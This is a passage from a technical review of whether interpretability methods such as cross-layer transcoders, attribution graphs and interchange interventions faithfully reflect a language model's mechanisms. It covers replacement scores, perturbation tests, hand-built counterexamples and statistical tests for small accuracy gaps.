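The result for 18L also may not hold for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the larger model in the "Texas" example. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, but its reconstruction error was 21.7%, nearly twice the error for 18L.

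Agreement can be much higher on narrow tasks, where researchers have reported up to 98.7% for small Qwen models. A narrow task may have only a few plausible answers, and the model may assign so much probability to the right one that moderate errors don't change its answer. Anthropic designed its filter to exclude such cases.

Other results come from models that are mostly intact. Mazur and colleagues fitted 32 transcoders, one for each image and text MLP in the first 16 of FLUX.1's 57 blocks. When they changed a feature to see its effect on the image, they used a transcoder only for the MLP containing that feature and left the rest of the model unchanged. This can show what one feature does, but it doesn't test whether the model could still produce the image with all 32 transcoders in place.

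### The local replacement model

Because a fully replaced model is wrong so often, Anthropic's researchers mostly study a corrected version of it, the local replacement model. They build a new one for each prompt:

1. They replace the MLPs with the CLT, as before.
2. They record the original model's attention patterns on the prompt, along with the factors it uses to rescale activations, and hold both fixed.
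3. At every layer and token, they add the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's prediction.

If the true output is 5 and the CLT predicts 3, adding a correction of 2 brings the total back to 5. Every activation and output of the local replacement model therefore exactly matches the original model's.

This exact match is not evidence of fidelity, because any transcoder would produce it. A transcoder with random features would match, and so would one with no features, since the correction would then be the entire MLP output. The residual path in hybrid concept bottlenecks has the same effect.

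The local replacement model lets researchers trace influence because, with attention and rescaling fixed, the input to each feature is an exact sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. Researchers draw these contributions as an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the possible outputs. The strength of an edge is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight.

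Error nodes have no inputs, so causes can't be traced back past them. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

Fixing the attention patterns also means that the graph can't explain why the model attends where it does. When the model correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to features that respond to text after "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that step depended on the attention patterns.

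### Completeness and replacement scores

Since the outputs always match, researchers instead measure how much of an attribution graph's influence comes from error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses the same two scores as Anthropic:

- The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the output.
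- The replacement score is the share of the output's influence that can be followed all the way back to the prompt's tokens through features alone.

To compute them, researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If *A* is the resulting table, adding up paths of every length gives the total influence of each node on every other:

```
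B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I
```

Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from one feature, that feature gets 80% of its input from a second feature, and the second feature gets 80% of its input from the prompt. Error nodes supply the other 20% at each step. The completeness score is 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

Longer paths therefore lower the replacement score even if each step is equally well explained. This seems to account for most of the CLT's advantage over per-layer transcoders. On one prompt, the CLT had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Raising each completeness to the power of the average path length, as in the example, gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the measured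 replacement scores, though the lengths and scores come from different prompts.

A shorter path can be less faithful to the original model. When 18L completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, while the CLT showed only a few in the first layer. If the original model strengthens "Copenhagen" step by step, the CLT's shorter path scores better but describes the mechanism less accurately.

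The scores also depend on sparsity and on the prompt. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* points out that a graph of all the MLP's original neurons has a replacement score of 1.0, because it leaves out nothing. Graphs small enough to read score lower. For one acronym prompt, completeness was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes and 0.70 for one with 55. In the work on turn-averaged SAEs, both scores rose as conversations got longer, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better dictionary.

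### Perturbation tests

Neither score shows that the original model works the way the graph suggests. To test that, researchers change a feature in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph's predictions.

Anthropic's researchers suppressed features in Claude 3.5 Haiku to test a graph of how it adds 36 and 59. The graph showed one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit but computed the last digit from 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not always what it would change to.

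When each feature was removed in turn on 20 prompts, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. A correlation of 1 would mean that the graph put all the effects in the right order.

If a graph shows feature A exciting B, and B exciting C, suppressing A will nearly always weaken B, because the researchers keep attention fixed and the edge from A to B comes from the same fixed weights. The effect on C is the informative result. Direct effects like that of A on B may account for part of the 0.72 correlation.

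The broadest test applied the same change to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Even if the replacement model's change is rescaled to fit the original's as closely as possible, a similarity of 0.8 leaves 36% of the squared change unexplained (1 − 0.8²). The discrepancies grew significantly over later layers, and larger dictionaries seemed to do slightly worse. The local replacement model is exact for the unchanged prompt, but its predictions become unreliable several layers after a change.

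A single case study is an easier test than replacing every MLP layer. *Circuit Tracing* acknowledges that its researchers usually changed several features at once and chose the layer where the effect was largest. They often had to push features well below zero because setting them to zero didn't meaningfully change the output.

The size of a steering effect can also depend more on the transcoder than on the model. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), a follow-up to Anthropic's finding that models plan rhymes in advance, applied one steering procedure to several open models and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). The best increase in the target's probability ranged from 3.8-fold to about 10 million-fold and varied with the choice of CLT. In one case the probability rose 157-fold but reached only 0.00045%. The paper recommends reporting the starting and final probabilities and the effect on the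 model's behaviour.

A perturbation test also needs a control. FLUX.1 tends to draw a "white stop sign" in red, so Mazur and colleagues suppressed its "red" feature together with three others. Across eight such prompts, the share of images with the requested colour rose from 36.2% to 82.1% when they chose the three from an attribution graph. It rose to 76.7% when they instead chose features that often fire alongside "red", which requires no graph, and the difference between the two methods wasn't statistically significant. Suppressing the graph's features destroyed the object in 13.8% of images, compared with 21.7% for the features chosen without it. This lower damage is better evidence for the graph than the change of colour, which both methods produced.

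### Neurons with a small correction

Anthropic's researchers had found that a replacement model built from a model's own neurons was worse than one built from transcoders. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski reported in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that, with a small correction, the neurons reproduce the model's outputs better than transcoders do.

They keep only the strongest neurons in each layer for each token, typically 32 to 128. In the MLPs they study, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and different inputs cause each, so they count each neuron as two features. They then adjust the output:

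```
Pruned MLP:  y = W_down × (strongest neuron activations)
Corrected:   ŷ = W_recon y + b
```

Each layer has a single matrix, *W_recon*. It changes the direction each neuron writes in but not when the neuron fires, so the neurons are as readable as before.

On Gemma 3 4B, this brought the KL divergence below that of transcoders but left FVU much higher. The KL result was similar on other models. Adding a second matrix that carries the layer's input directly to its output didn't improve KL divergence but did lower FVU, which fell below the transcoders' level in the comparison across models. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that transcoders capture some information that improves reconstruction but isn't relevant to the model's behaviour.

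The comparison favours the neurons in one respect, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence and compared it with existing transcoders that had no such correction. Karvonen's brief fine-tuning on KL divergence improved SAEs, so it might also close some of the gap for transcoders. This doesn't affect the finding that extra terms can lower FVU without lowering KL divergence, which comes from comparing different versions of the corrected neurons with each other.

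The choice of measure determines which method looks better. The table summarises the results, mainly for Gemma 3 4B.

| Measure | Better result |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model | Corrected neurons |
| FVU, with one correction matrix | Transcoders |
| Replacement score at 10 to 100 active features | Gemma Scope transcoders, but not TopK transcoders |
| Probing with a single feature | Neurons |
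| Finding features for specific word pairs | Transcoders |
| Interpretability of the strongest activations | About equal |
| Interpretability over the full range of activations | Transcoders |

FVU counts every error in an MLP's output by its size, even if later layers don't respond to it, while KL divergence counts only errors that change the predictions. FVU therefore can't show whether a replacement reproduces a model's predictions, which requires measuring KL divergence or agreement with every layer replaced. Researchers who want to study the intermediate activations can't rely on a low KL divergence alone, because the corrected neurons achieve one while reconstructing those activations poorly.

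Shabalin and Piotrowski class the "replacement score", like FVU, as a measure of reconstruction, because researchers compute it with the original model's errors added back in. Despite its name, it doesn't measure how well the fully replaced model performs.

### Features that copy single neurons

Many transcoder features are near-copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if its read and write directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In one transcoder two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features make up 8.9% of the features but 63.8% of the activations. They are rare in early layers.

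To find out which features reflect the MLP's computation, the researchers compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number would change if each input number changed slightly. The transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of one contribution from each active feature. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, it had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. In late layers, pruned neurons without any correction did at least as well as the full transcoder.

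Derivatives matter because a perturbation test changes an activation and measures the effect. A transcoder can predict an MLP's output accurately on ordinary text and still be wrong about how that output would change under a perturbation. Neither FVU on ordinary text nor agreement measures this error.

The other features were also less reproducible. When the researchers trained two transcoders with about 256,000 features each from different random starting points, only about 20,400 features had a close match in the other transcoder, and 62% of those were neuron features. With 1 million features, the number of matches rose only to about 22,000. In TopK transcoders, many of the other features stayed close to their random starting directions, as in the soft-frozen SAEs. This depends on the training method, since most of the active features in a JumpReLU transcoder moved far from their starting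 directions.

Some of the remaining features may still represent something real. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that detect specific pairs of words, such as "social security". For 75.6% of the pairs, the passage that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the pair, compared with almost none for neurons. They also found that Gemma 3 4B represented "red" with three neurons that each responded to unrelated things as well, and that transcoder features combining two to four neurons isolated the colour more cleanly. A feature that mixed three or more neurons equally would usually be too unlike any one of them to count as a neuron feature, even if the MLP relied on that mix. The researchers are unsure how far the original model represents the concepts in these examples.

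Most of these results concern per-layer transcoders, so they don't directly test the cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) in Anthropic's work. In two small open CLTs, features that wrote more to later layers tended to resemble single neurons less. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are not faithful to the original model. The evidence is indirect because they didn't compare the effects of perturbing those connections with effects in the original model.

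## Explanations with matching outputs and a different mechanism

The clearest evidence that a transcoder can find the wrong mechanism comes from a hand-built network, where researchers knew every step because they had chosen it.

### A two-step network explained in one step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses a hand-built network that computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*). Each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two MLP layers, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero:

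```
Layer 1:  e = ReLU(a − b − 1)     f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
          g = ReLU(c − d − 1)     h = ReLU(d − c − 1)
Layer 2:  i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)
```

If *a* and *b* differ, either *e* or *f* is 1. If *c* and *d* differ, either *g* or *h* is 1. The sum reaches 2 only when both pairs differ, so *i* is 1 when the whole expression is true and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on the network's activations for all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly but used only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of these correspond to the four input combinations that make the expression true. The table follows one of those combinations, *a* = 1, *b* = −1, *c* = −1 and *d* = 1.

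| | Network | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Computes *e* = 1 and *h* = 1 | One feature recognises the whole combination and writes *e* = 1 and *h* = 1 |
| Layer 2 | Adds *e* and *h*, subtracts 1 and gets *i* = 1 | No feature is active, and the layer 1 feature writes *i* = 1 |

A feature such as ReLU(*a* − *b* − *c* + *d* − 3) can do this because it equals 1 for this combination and 0 for the other 15. When the expression is false, the CLT activates two or three features, whose contributions to *i* cancel out.

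The CLT has therefore replaced a calculation with a lookup table. If someone deletes *h* between the layers, the network computes 1 − 1 = 0 and changes its answer to false, but the CLT still writes *i* = 1. Per-layer transcoders, which can't write to later layers, learned a second-layer feature that reads *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*, as the real neuron does.

### Why the sparsity penalty favours the shortcut

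An explanation that followed the network neuron by neuron would need three active features for this input (*e*, *h* and *i*). The shortcut needs only one, so a penalty on active features favors it.

Writing to extra layers also adds little to a CLT feature's training penalty. *CLT-Forge* (2026) sets out a training objective in which the penalty on a feature depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all its decoder weights. If a feature writes with strength 1 to each of four layers, that length is √4, or 2. With an activation of 1 and a scaling constant of 1, the penalty is tanh(2), about 0.96. Four separate features that each write to one layer would have a total penalty of 4 × tanh(1), about 3.05. A TopK transcoder limits only the number of active features, so writing to extra layers adds no penalty.

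The shortcut needs more features in total. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, the two-step network would need 21 neurons, while a lookup table would need a feature for each of 1,024 true combinations. A CLT with millions of features might still have enough to use shortcuts for common patterns.

One possible remedy is to penalise each layer's decoder weights separately, so that writing to four layers incurs the same penalty as using four features. The researchers had not trained a cross-layer transcoder this way. Someone who tried it on a Qwen 3 model saw little difference in how active features were spread across the layers.

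### Indirect evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

If cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for real language models take the same shortcut, they should perform too much of their computation in early layers. The researchers trained a CLT on GPT-2 small with 10,000 features per layer and found that the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers of active features in every layer, so GPT-2's activations alone don't explain the imbalance.

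In attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the top prediction came from its first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, all layers contributed about equally. This comparison is less controlled because different groups trained the two sets of transcoders.

Early concentration could also occur in a faithful CLT, since a CLT is meant to represent a repeatedly amplified feature only once. Not all CLTs concentrate on early layers. The one in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) could divide a fixed number of active features among the layers of Qwen3-8B in any proportion, and it put most of them in the intermediate layers, which were the hardest to reconstruct.

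A case study on Gemma-2-2B shows how much the choice of transcoder can change the explanation. The researchers examined how the model predicts "sell" in the MIT software licence's phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Per-layer transcoders had one group of features for forms of the word "sell" and another for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb-list features fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these features. Its graph ran almost directly from the first two layers to the answer, as if the model had memorised the text.

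The researchers favour the explanation with the verb-list features but acknowledge that it could be wrong. Gemma might instead use a shallow lookup here, in which case the intermediate step is an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

### The absolute-value example

Transcoders for a single layer can also learn the wrong mechanism. Olah demonstrates this with a network that computes the absolute value of each input separately, as ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). Trained on random inputs, a transcoder learned almost exactly those two features for each input. Olah then replaced about 5% of the training data with copies of a single point, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder now learned an additional feature, which fires on *p* and writes *p*:

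```
contribution to the output = p × ReLU(λ (p · x) − b)
```

Suppose λ is 1 and *b* is 2. At the repeated point, *p* · *x* is 3, so the feature has a strength of 1 and outputs the correct answer, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The network produces this answer with three neurons and has no separate mechanism for *p*. The transcoder memorised the point because it could then use one active feature instead of three. Its ordinary features for those three inputs shifted so that they no longer fired on *p*. Olah found that the amount of memorisation depended on the product of how often the point was repeated and how strongly training rewarded sparsity.

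The memorised feature matches the network's output at *p* but not near it. If the first input falls from 1 to 0.9, the network's first three outputs become (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature produces (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

### Matching the Jacobian

The Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes with each input, makes this error visible. For the first three inputs and outputs at *p*, the tables are:

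```
Network        Memorised feature
[1  0  0]      [1  1  1]
[0  1  0]      [1  1  1]
[0  0  1]      [1  1  1]
```

Olah proposed adding the squared difference between the two tables to the transcoder's training loss. Here it is 6, because six entries differ by 1. Computing whole Jacobians during training would be extremely expensive, but there is a cheap way to estimate the difference:

```
‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖² = average of ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²
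```

The average is over random vectors *v* with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1. For *v* = (1, 1, −1), the network's table gives (1, 1, −1) and the feature's gives (1, 1, 1), so the squared difference is 4. For *v* = (1, 1, 1), the squared difference is 12. The average over all eight vectors with entries of 1 or −1 is 6.

With this penalty, the transcoder no longer learned the memorised feature, although its features for the three affected inputs remained slightly rotated. Olah calls the result very preliminary and notes that a transcoder can get around the sparsity penalty by learning barely active features with large weights, which change the Jacobian but add little to the penalty. The tanh form of the penalty reduces this problem.

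The other limit is that matching the Jacobian perfectly may be undesirable in a real model. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things, the Jacobian will contain one large component for that feature and nine small ones for the rest. A transcoder that matched all ten would copy side effects of how the model stores its features.

A Jacobian penalty might also detect the Boolean shortcut. The CLT has no active features in the second layer, so its output there doesn't respond to changes in *e*, *f*, *g* or *h*. Olah tested the penalty only on a single-layer network.

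### Simplified transformers on new data

An explanation with the wrong mechanism may match the network on familiar data but fail on new data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers they had trained. One task was to close brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The transformers were perfect on new sequences with familiar bracket patterns, nearly perfect on unfamiliar patterns, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

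The second of the transformer's two attention layers finds the opening bracket that needs closing. It computes a query for the current position and a key for each earlier one, and attends most to the positions whose keys match the query best. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions in which the queries and keys varied most, using singular value decomposition (SVD).
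- They replaced each query and key with the centre of its nearest cluster.
- They made the layer attend only to the single best match (one-hot attention).

They fitted the directions and clusters to 1,000 training sequences. One-hot attention needs no data.

A simplified model that kept only 4 of the original 32 dimensions agreed with the original on nearly 100% of predictions for familiar bracket patterns. Agreement fell considerably on unfamiliar patterns, although the original still handled them almost perfectly. Clustering had the same weakness, so anyone who relied on either simplification would have underestimated the network. One-hot attention matched the original closely except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate and would have led to an overestimate.

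The simplified models seem to have kept coarse information about nesting depth, such as whether it was odd or even, but blurred the exact depth. The coarse information was often enough on familiar patterns.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. When they applied SVD to one attention head at a time, agreement with the original model was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, counting only characters that the original predicted correctly. The largest gap came from a head that helps the model copy words from earlier in the code. Reducing this head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in a language the model was not trained on.

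The gap in agreement didn't appear on Java code with deeper nesting than in the models' training data, perhaps because the surrounding code usually gives other clues to the right bracket. Fitting the simplifications to more varied data might narrow the gap, though features that matter only in rare cases could still be too weak for SVD to keep.

### Circuits from weight-sparse transformers

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to explain. In 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Leo Gao trained transformers in which most weights are zero, then removed every part that wasn't needed for a narrow task. They claimed the remaining circuits are interpretable and smaller than those from ordinary transformers.

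A later replication largely confirmed both claims, but also found that the circuits could be unfaithful to the model they came from. In one test, the circuit had to predict the word after a phrase such as "when Leo ran", giving "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one, a nonsense task that the model had no reason to have learned. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the corresponding real task of predicting "he" or "she". Pruning can evidently create a new ability as well as isolate an existing one.

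Circuits for real tasks also differed from the full model. In the "he" or "she" task, the full model used an attention head that focused on the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every word, and the circuit worked only because it kept nodes that respond almost only to names. Some other nodes changed their meaning, including one that fired positively on male names in the full model and negatively on female names after pruning.

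The clearest failure came from a task with two names. In a sentence like "when Mia was at the store, Leo urged", the model should continue with "her", to match the first name. All the examples used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right on 89% of these mixed-gender sentences and 81% of sentences with two names of the same gender, so it can't have relied mainly on the opposite-gender rule. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that were almost always wrong when both names had the same gender.

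These results count against the pruning procedure but leave open whether training with sparse weights is worthwhile. The replication also set removed activations to zero, while Gao's team had set them to their average values. Using averages gave much larger circuits, with around 100 nodes for the pronoun task, but these circuits may have been more faithful.

### Interchange interventions

Researchers can test a proposed mechanism more directly by swapping an intermediate value between two inputs. This is an interchange intervention, and it works as follows:

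1. Choose a base input and a source input, and run the explanation and the network on both.
2. In the explanation's run on the base, replace one intermediate value with its value from the source, and compute the new answer.
3. Make the corresponding replacement in the network.
4. Check whether the two answers match.

In the Boolean network, the expression is false for both the base (1, 1, −1, 1) and the source (1, −1, −1, −1). Suppose the explanation is that the network computes *a* XOR *b* as a separate step. Then replacing the base's value for that step with the source's should make the expression true, because *c* XOR *d* is already true in the base. In the network, the step corresponds to *e* and *f*. Copying their source values into the base gives *e* = 1 and *f* = 0, while *h* is still 1, so *i* becomes 1 as predicted. Making the same swap in the CLT's predicted values for *e* and *f*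 would leave *i* at 0, because the CLT doesn't use them to compute *i*.

A high-level description of a network is a causal abstraction of it if interventions on the two have matching effects. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two give matching answers. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that if the base and source are always the same input, it only measures how often their ordinary outputs match.

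A trained network rarely has separate neurons for a step like *a* XOR *b*, so researchers learn an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activations as new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates and convert the result back into activations. The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains the map to make the network's answers match the explanation's after each swap. Most researchers allow only rotations because they assume that networks represent concepts as directions.

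### When any algorithm fits any network

The score is meaningless if the alignment map is flexible enough. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, under fairly weak assumptions, that for any algorithm for a task and any network that solves the task, some alignment map fits the algorithm to the network. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every possible answer has an activation that produces it. Roughly, the activations then identify the base and the source. A flexible enough map can use them to compute the required answer and produce an activation that yields it, so the map performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

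Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that ordinary training can find such maps. The task was to complete a sentence like "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. Nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialised language models, which have learned no mechanism. Flexible maps could also align the algorithm with Pythia models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task.

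Some of the overfitting showed up on new inputs. The map's accuracy on the test set was low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences.

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't solve the problem completely. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output. Suppose a language model stores a subject's gender as *s*, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and chooses a plural verb if another number, *n*, is positive. Gender plays no part in choosing the verb. Both subjects are singular, so *n* is −1 for each. A linear map can define new coordinates *u* = *s* + *n* and *w* = *s*:

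| | *s* | *n* | *u* | *w* | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, "The man" | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | is |
| Source, "The woman" | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | is |
| Base with the source's *u* | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | are |

Swapping *u* makes the verb plural, as though the model used gender to choose the verb. Sutter and Yao's team found a map with this effect in the language model Pythia-1B, and the map worked on held-out sentences.

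The second example is more worrying because the mechanism is plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, it might store whether to carry a 1 from the units to the tens. Swapping a two-dimensional part of the activations, found with a slightly extended rotation, changed the tens digit as predicted. But deleting that part lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random two-dimensional parts left it at 99.12% on average. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on the supposed carry signal, but not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

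The same weakness might affect the licence example, where the features that fire on verb lists and change a verb's form when suppressed could also combine two unrelated directions. Sutter and Yao's team speculate that sparse autoencoders could merge directions this way but didn't test it.

### Does the mechanism matter if the predictions are right?

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation with the wrong steps is a problem in itself. One researcher who commented on the Boolean result cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1. A lookup table can fail this test. For the input (1, 1, −1, 2), the network computes *h* = 2 and *i* = 1, but a table of four features of the form ReLU(*a* − *b* − *c* + *d* − 3), one for each true combination, gives *i* = 0.

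One of the researchers behind the Boolean example replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two methods of multiplication, like two sorting algorithms, could give the same output for every input, including new ones, but an explanation of one would still be wrong for the other.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) take a position closer to the first. They accept that a network can count as implementing an algorithm even if the alignment map is very complicated, because people can still use the map to control the network. But they hold that a good explanation should usually also predict what the network will do in new situations.

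An example is the task of judging whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One system checks each pair and compares the results. Another checks the first pair but computes the final answer directly from all four objects, without checking the second pair separately. However, its final answer and its result for the first pair together determine whether the second pair matches, so a suitable map makes the two systems equivalent.

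Geiger and colleagues argue that the difference matters for generalisation. A child who checks each pair separately should be able to do the task with arrows after learning to tell whether two arrows match. There is little reason to expect the same of a system if the map relies on quantities foreign to how that system works. They therefore think the choice of map depends on what the explanation is for, including whether it has to predict the effects of further training.

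Prediction is a more demanding standard than it seems, because nobody can test every input in advance. Friedman and colleagues' simplified models matched the original networks on familiar patterns but failed on unfamiliar ones. Knowing the mechanism is valuable partly because it gives a reason to trust predictions about untested cases.

The difference in mechanism also matters to anyone who wants to change the network. The Boolean network and its CLT agree on all 16 inputs, but someone using the CLT to choose edits would wrongly conclude that deleting *h* has no effect on the answer.

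## How to report and test a small gap

The cases so far report losses in different units, and few include a test of whether a small loss could be due to chance. The unit and the precision of the measurement both affect how much a reported gap means.

### One loss in seven forms

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measured the damage from one SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B in enough detail to express it in several ways. The last three rows of the table come from ordinary text and the others from HellaSwag, where random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

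| Form | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | 63.4 − 58.2 | 5.2 points |
| Ratio of accuracies | 58.2 / 63.4 | 92% |
| Ratio after subtracting chance | 33.2 / 38.4 | 86% |
| Increase in wrong answers | 41.8 / 36.6 − 1 | 14% |
| Loss recovered, with uniform guessing as the baseline | (16.97 − 6.21) / (16.97 − 5.29) | 92% |
| Increase in loss | 6.21 − 5.29 | 0.92 bits |
| Agreement on the next token | – | 67% |

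More is missing than the two figures of 92% suggest. An increase of 0.92 bits nearly halves the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the correct token, and the top prediction changes for one token in three.

The compute equivalent can look even worse. Nobody has published one for this SAE, but for GPT-4, 98.2% loss recovered corresponded to a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

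Ratios are hard to interpret because they depend on the starting accuracy. Tagaris and Stafylopatis describe a fall from 60% to 50% accuracy as 83.3% fidelity, but the same 10-point fall from 95% would give 89.5%. A 1-point gap increases the errors of a 90% accurate network by a tenth, but doubles the errors of a 99% accurate one.

Tagaris and Stafylopatis also multiply their ratio by the share of the input that the model ignores, to get a single index of fidelity and interpretability. The index doesn't distinguish a model that keeps 90% of its accuracy and ignores half the input from one that keeps half its accuracy and ignores 90% of the input, because both score 0.45.

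If a paper gives both accuracies and the chance level, readers can calculate any of the accuracy ratios but not agreement, so the paper has to report agreement separately.

### Testing the 1,000-image gap

In the 1,000-image example, the network labels 900 images correctly and the extract 890. The table shows the two extreme ways this can happen.

| | Shared errors | Separate errors |
|---|---|---|
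| Both right | 890 | 790 |
| Network alone right | 10 | 110 |
| Extract alone right | 0 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 0 |

McNemar's test, the standard test for two classifiers on the same examples, uses only the images on which exactly one of them is right. If the two are equally accurate, each of these images is like a fair coin toss between them. The exact two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

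```
Shared errors:    p = 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.002
Separate errors:  p = 2 × P(100 or fewer heads in 210 tosses) ≈ 0.53
```

For a confidence interval, score each image 1 if only the network is right, −1 if only the extract is right and 0 otherwise. The average score is the accuracy gap. If *b* and *c* are the numbers of images that only the network and only the extract get right, and *N* is the total, the variance formula in Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), *When LLMs get significantly worse*, gives:

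```
Standard error = √( [(b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)²] / N )

Shared errors:    √((0.010 − 0.0001) / 1,000) = 0.31 points
Separate errors:  √((0.210 − 0.0001) / 1,000) = 1.45 points
```

Multiplying the standard errors by 1.96 gives 95% intervals of 1 ± 0.6 points and 1 ± 2.8 points. The same 1-point gap is clear evidence of a loss in the first case but is consistent with no loss in the second.

A common mistake is to treat the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of images. That gives about 1 ± 2.7 points in both cases, an interval more than four times too wide when the errors are shared. Kübler and colleagues estimate that the mistake roughly doubles the apparent uncertainty in typical comparisons of compressed language models.

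The exact test tends to give p-values that are too large when samples are small. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake recommend the mid-p version in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013). This version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. In one medical data set with a split of 16 to 6, it lowered p from 0.053 to 0.035. In the image example, the mid-p values are about 0.001 and 0.49, so the conclusions don't change.

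### "Not significant" and "equivalent"

A p-value of 0.53 doesn't show that the extract with separate errors is as accurate as the network. The interval runs from 1.8 points better than the network to 3.8 points worse, so the test had too little data to decide. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, say that reading such results as "no difference" is one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science.

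An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before the experiment, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large, and the data have to reject it. The usual procedure, which Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*, runs two one-sided tests, one against a loss as large as the margin and the other against a gain of that size. Both succeed at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. With a margin of 2 points, the image example gives:

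| | Significant difference? | 90% interval for the loss | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | Yes | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes |
| Separate errors | No | −1.4 to 3.4 | No |

The extract with a statistically significant loss passes the test, and the extract without one fails. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the stricter 95% interval, which gives the same results here.

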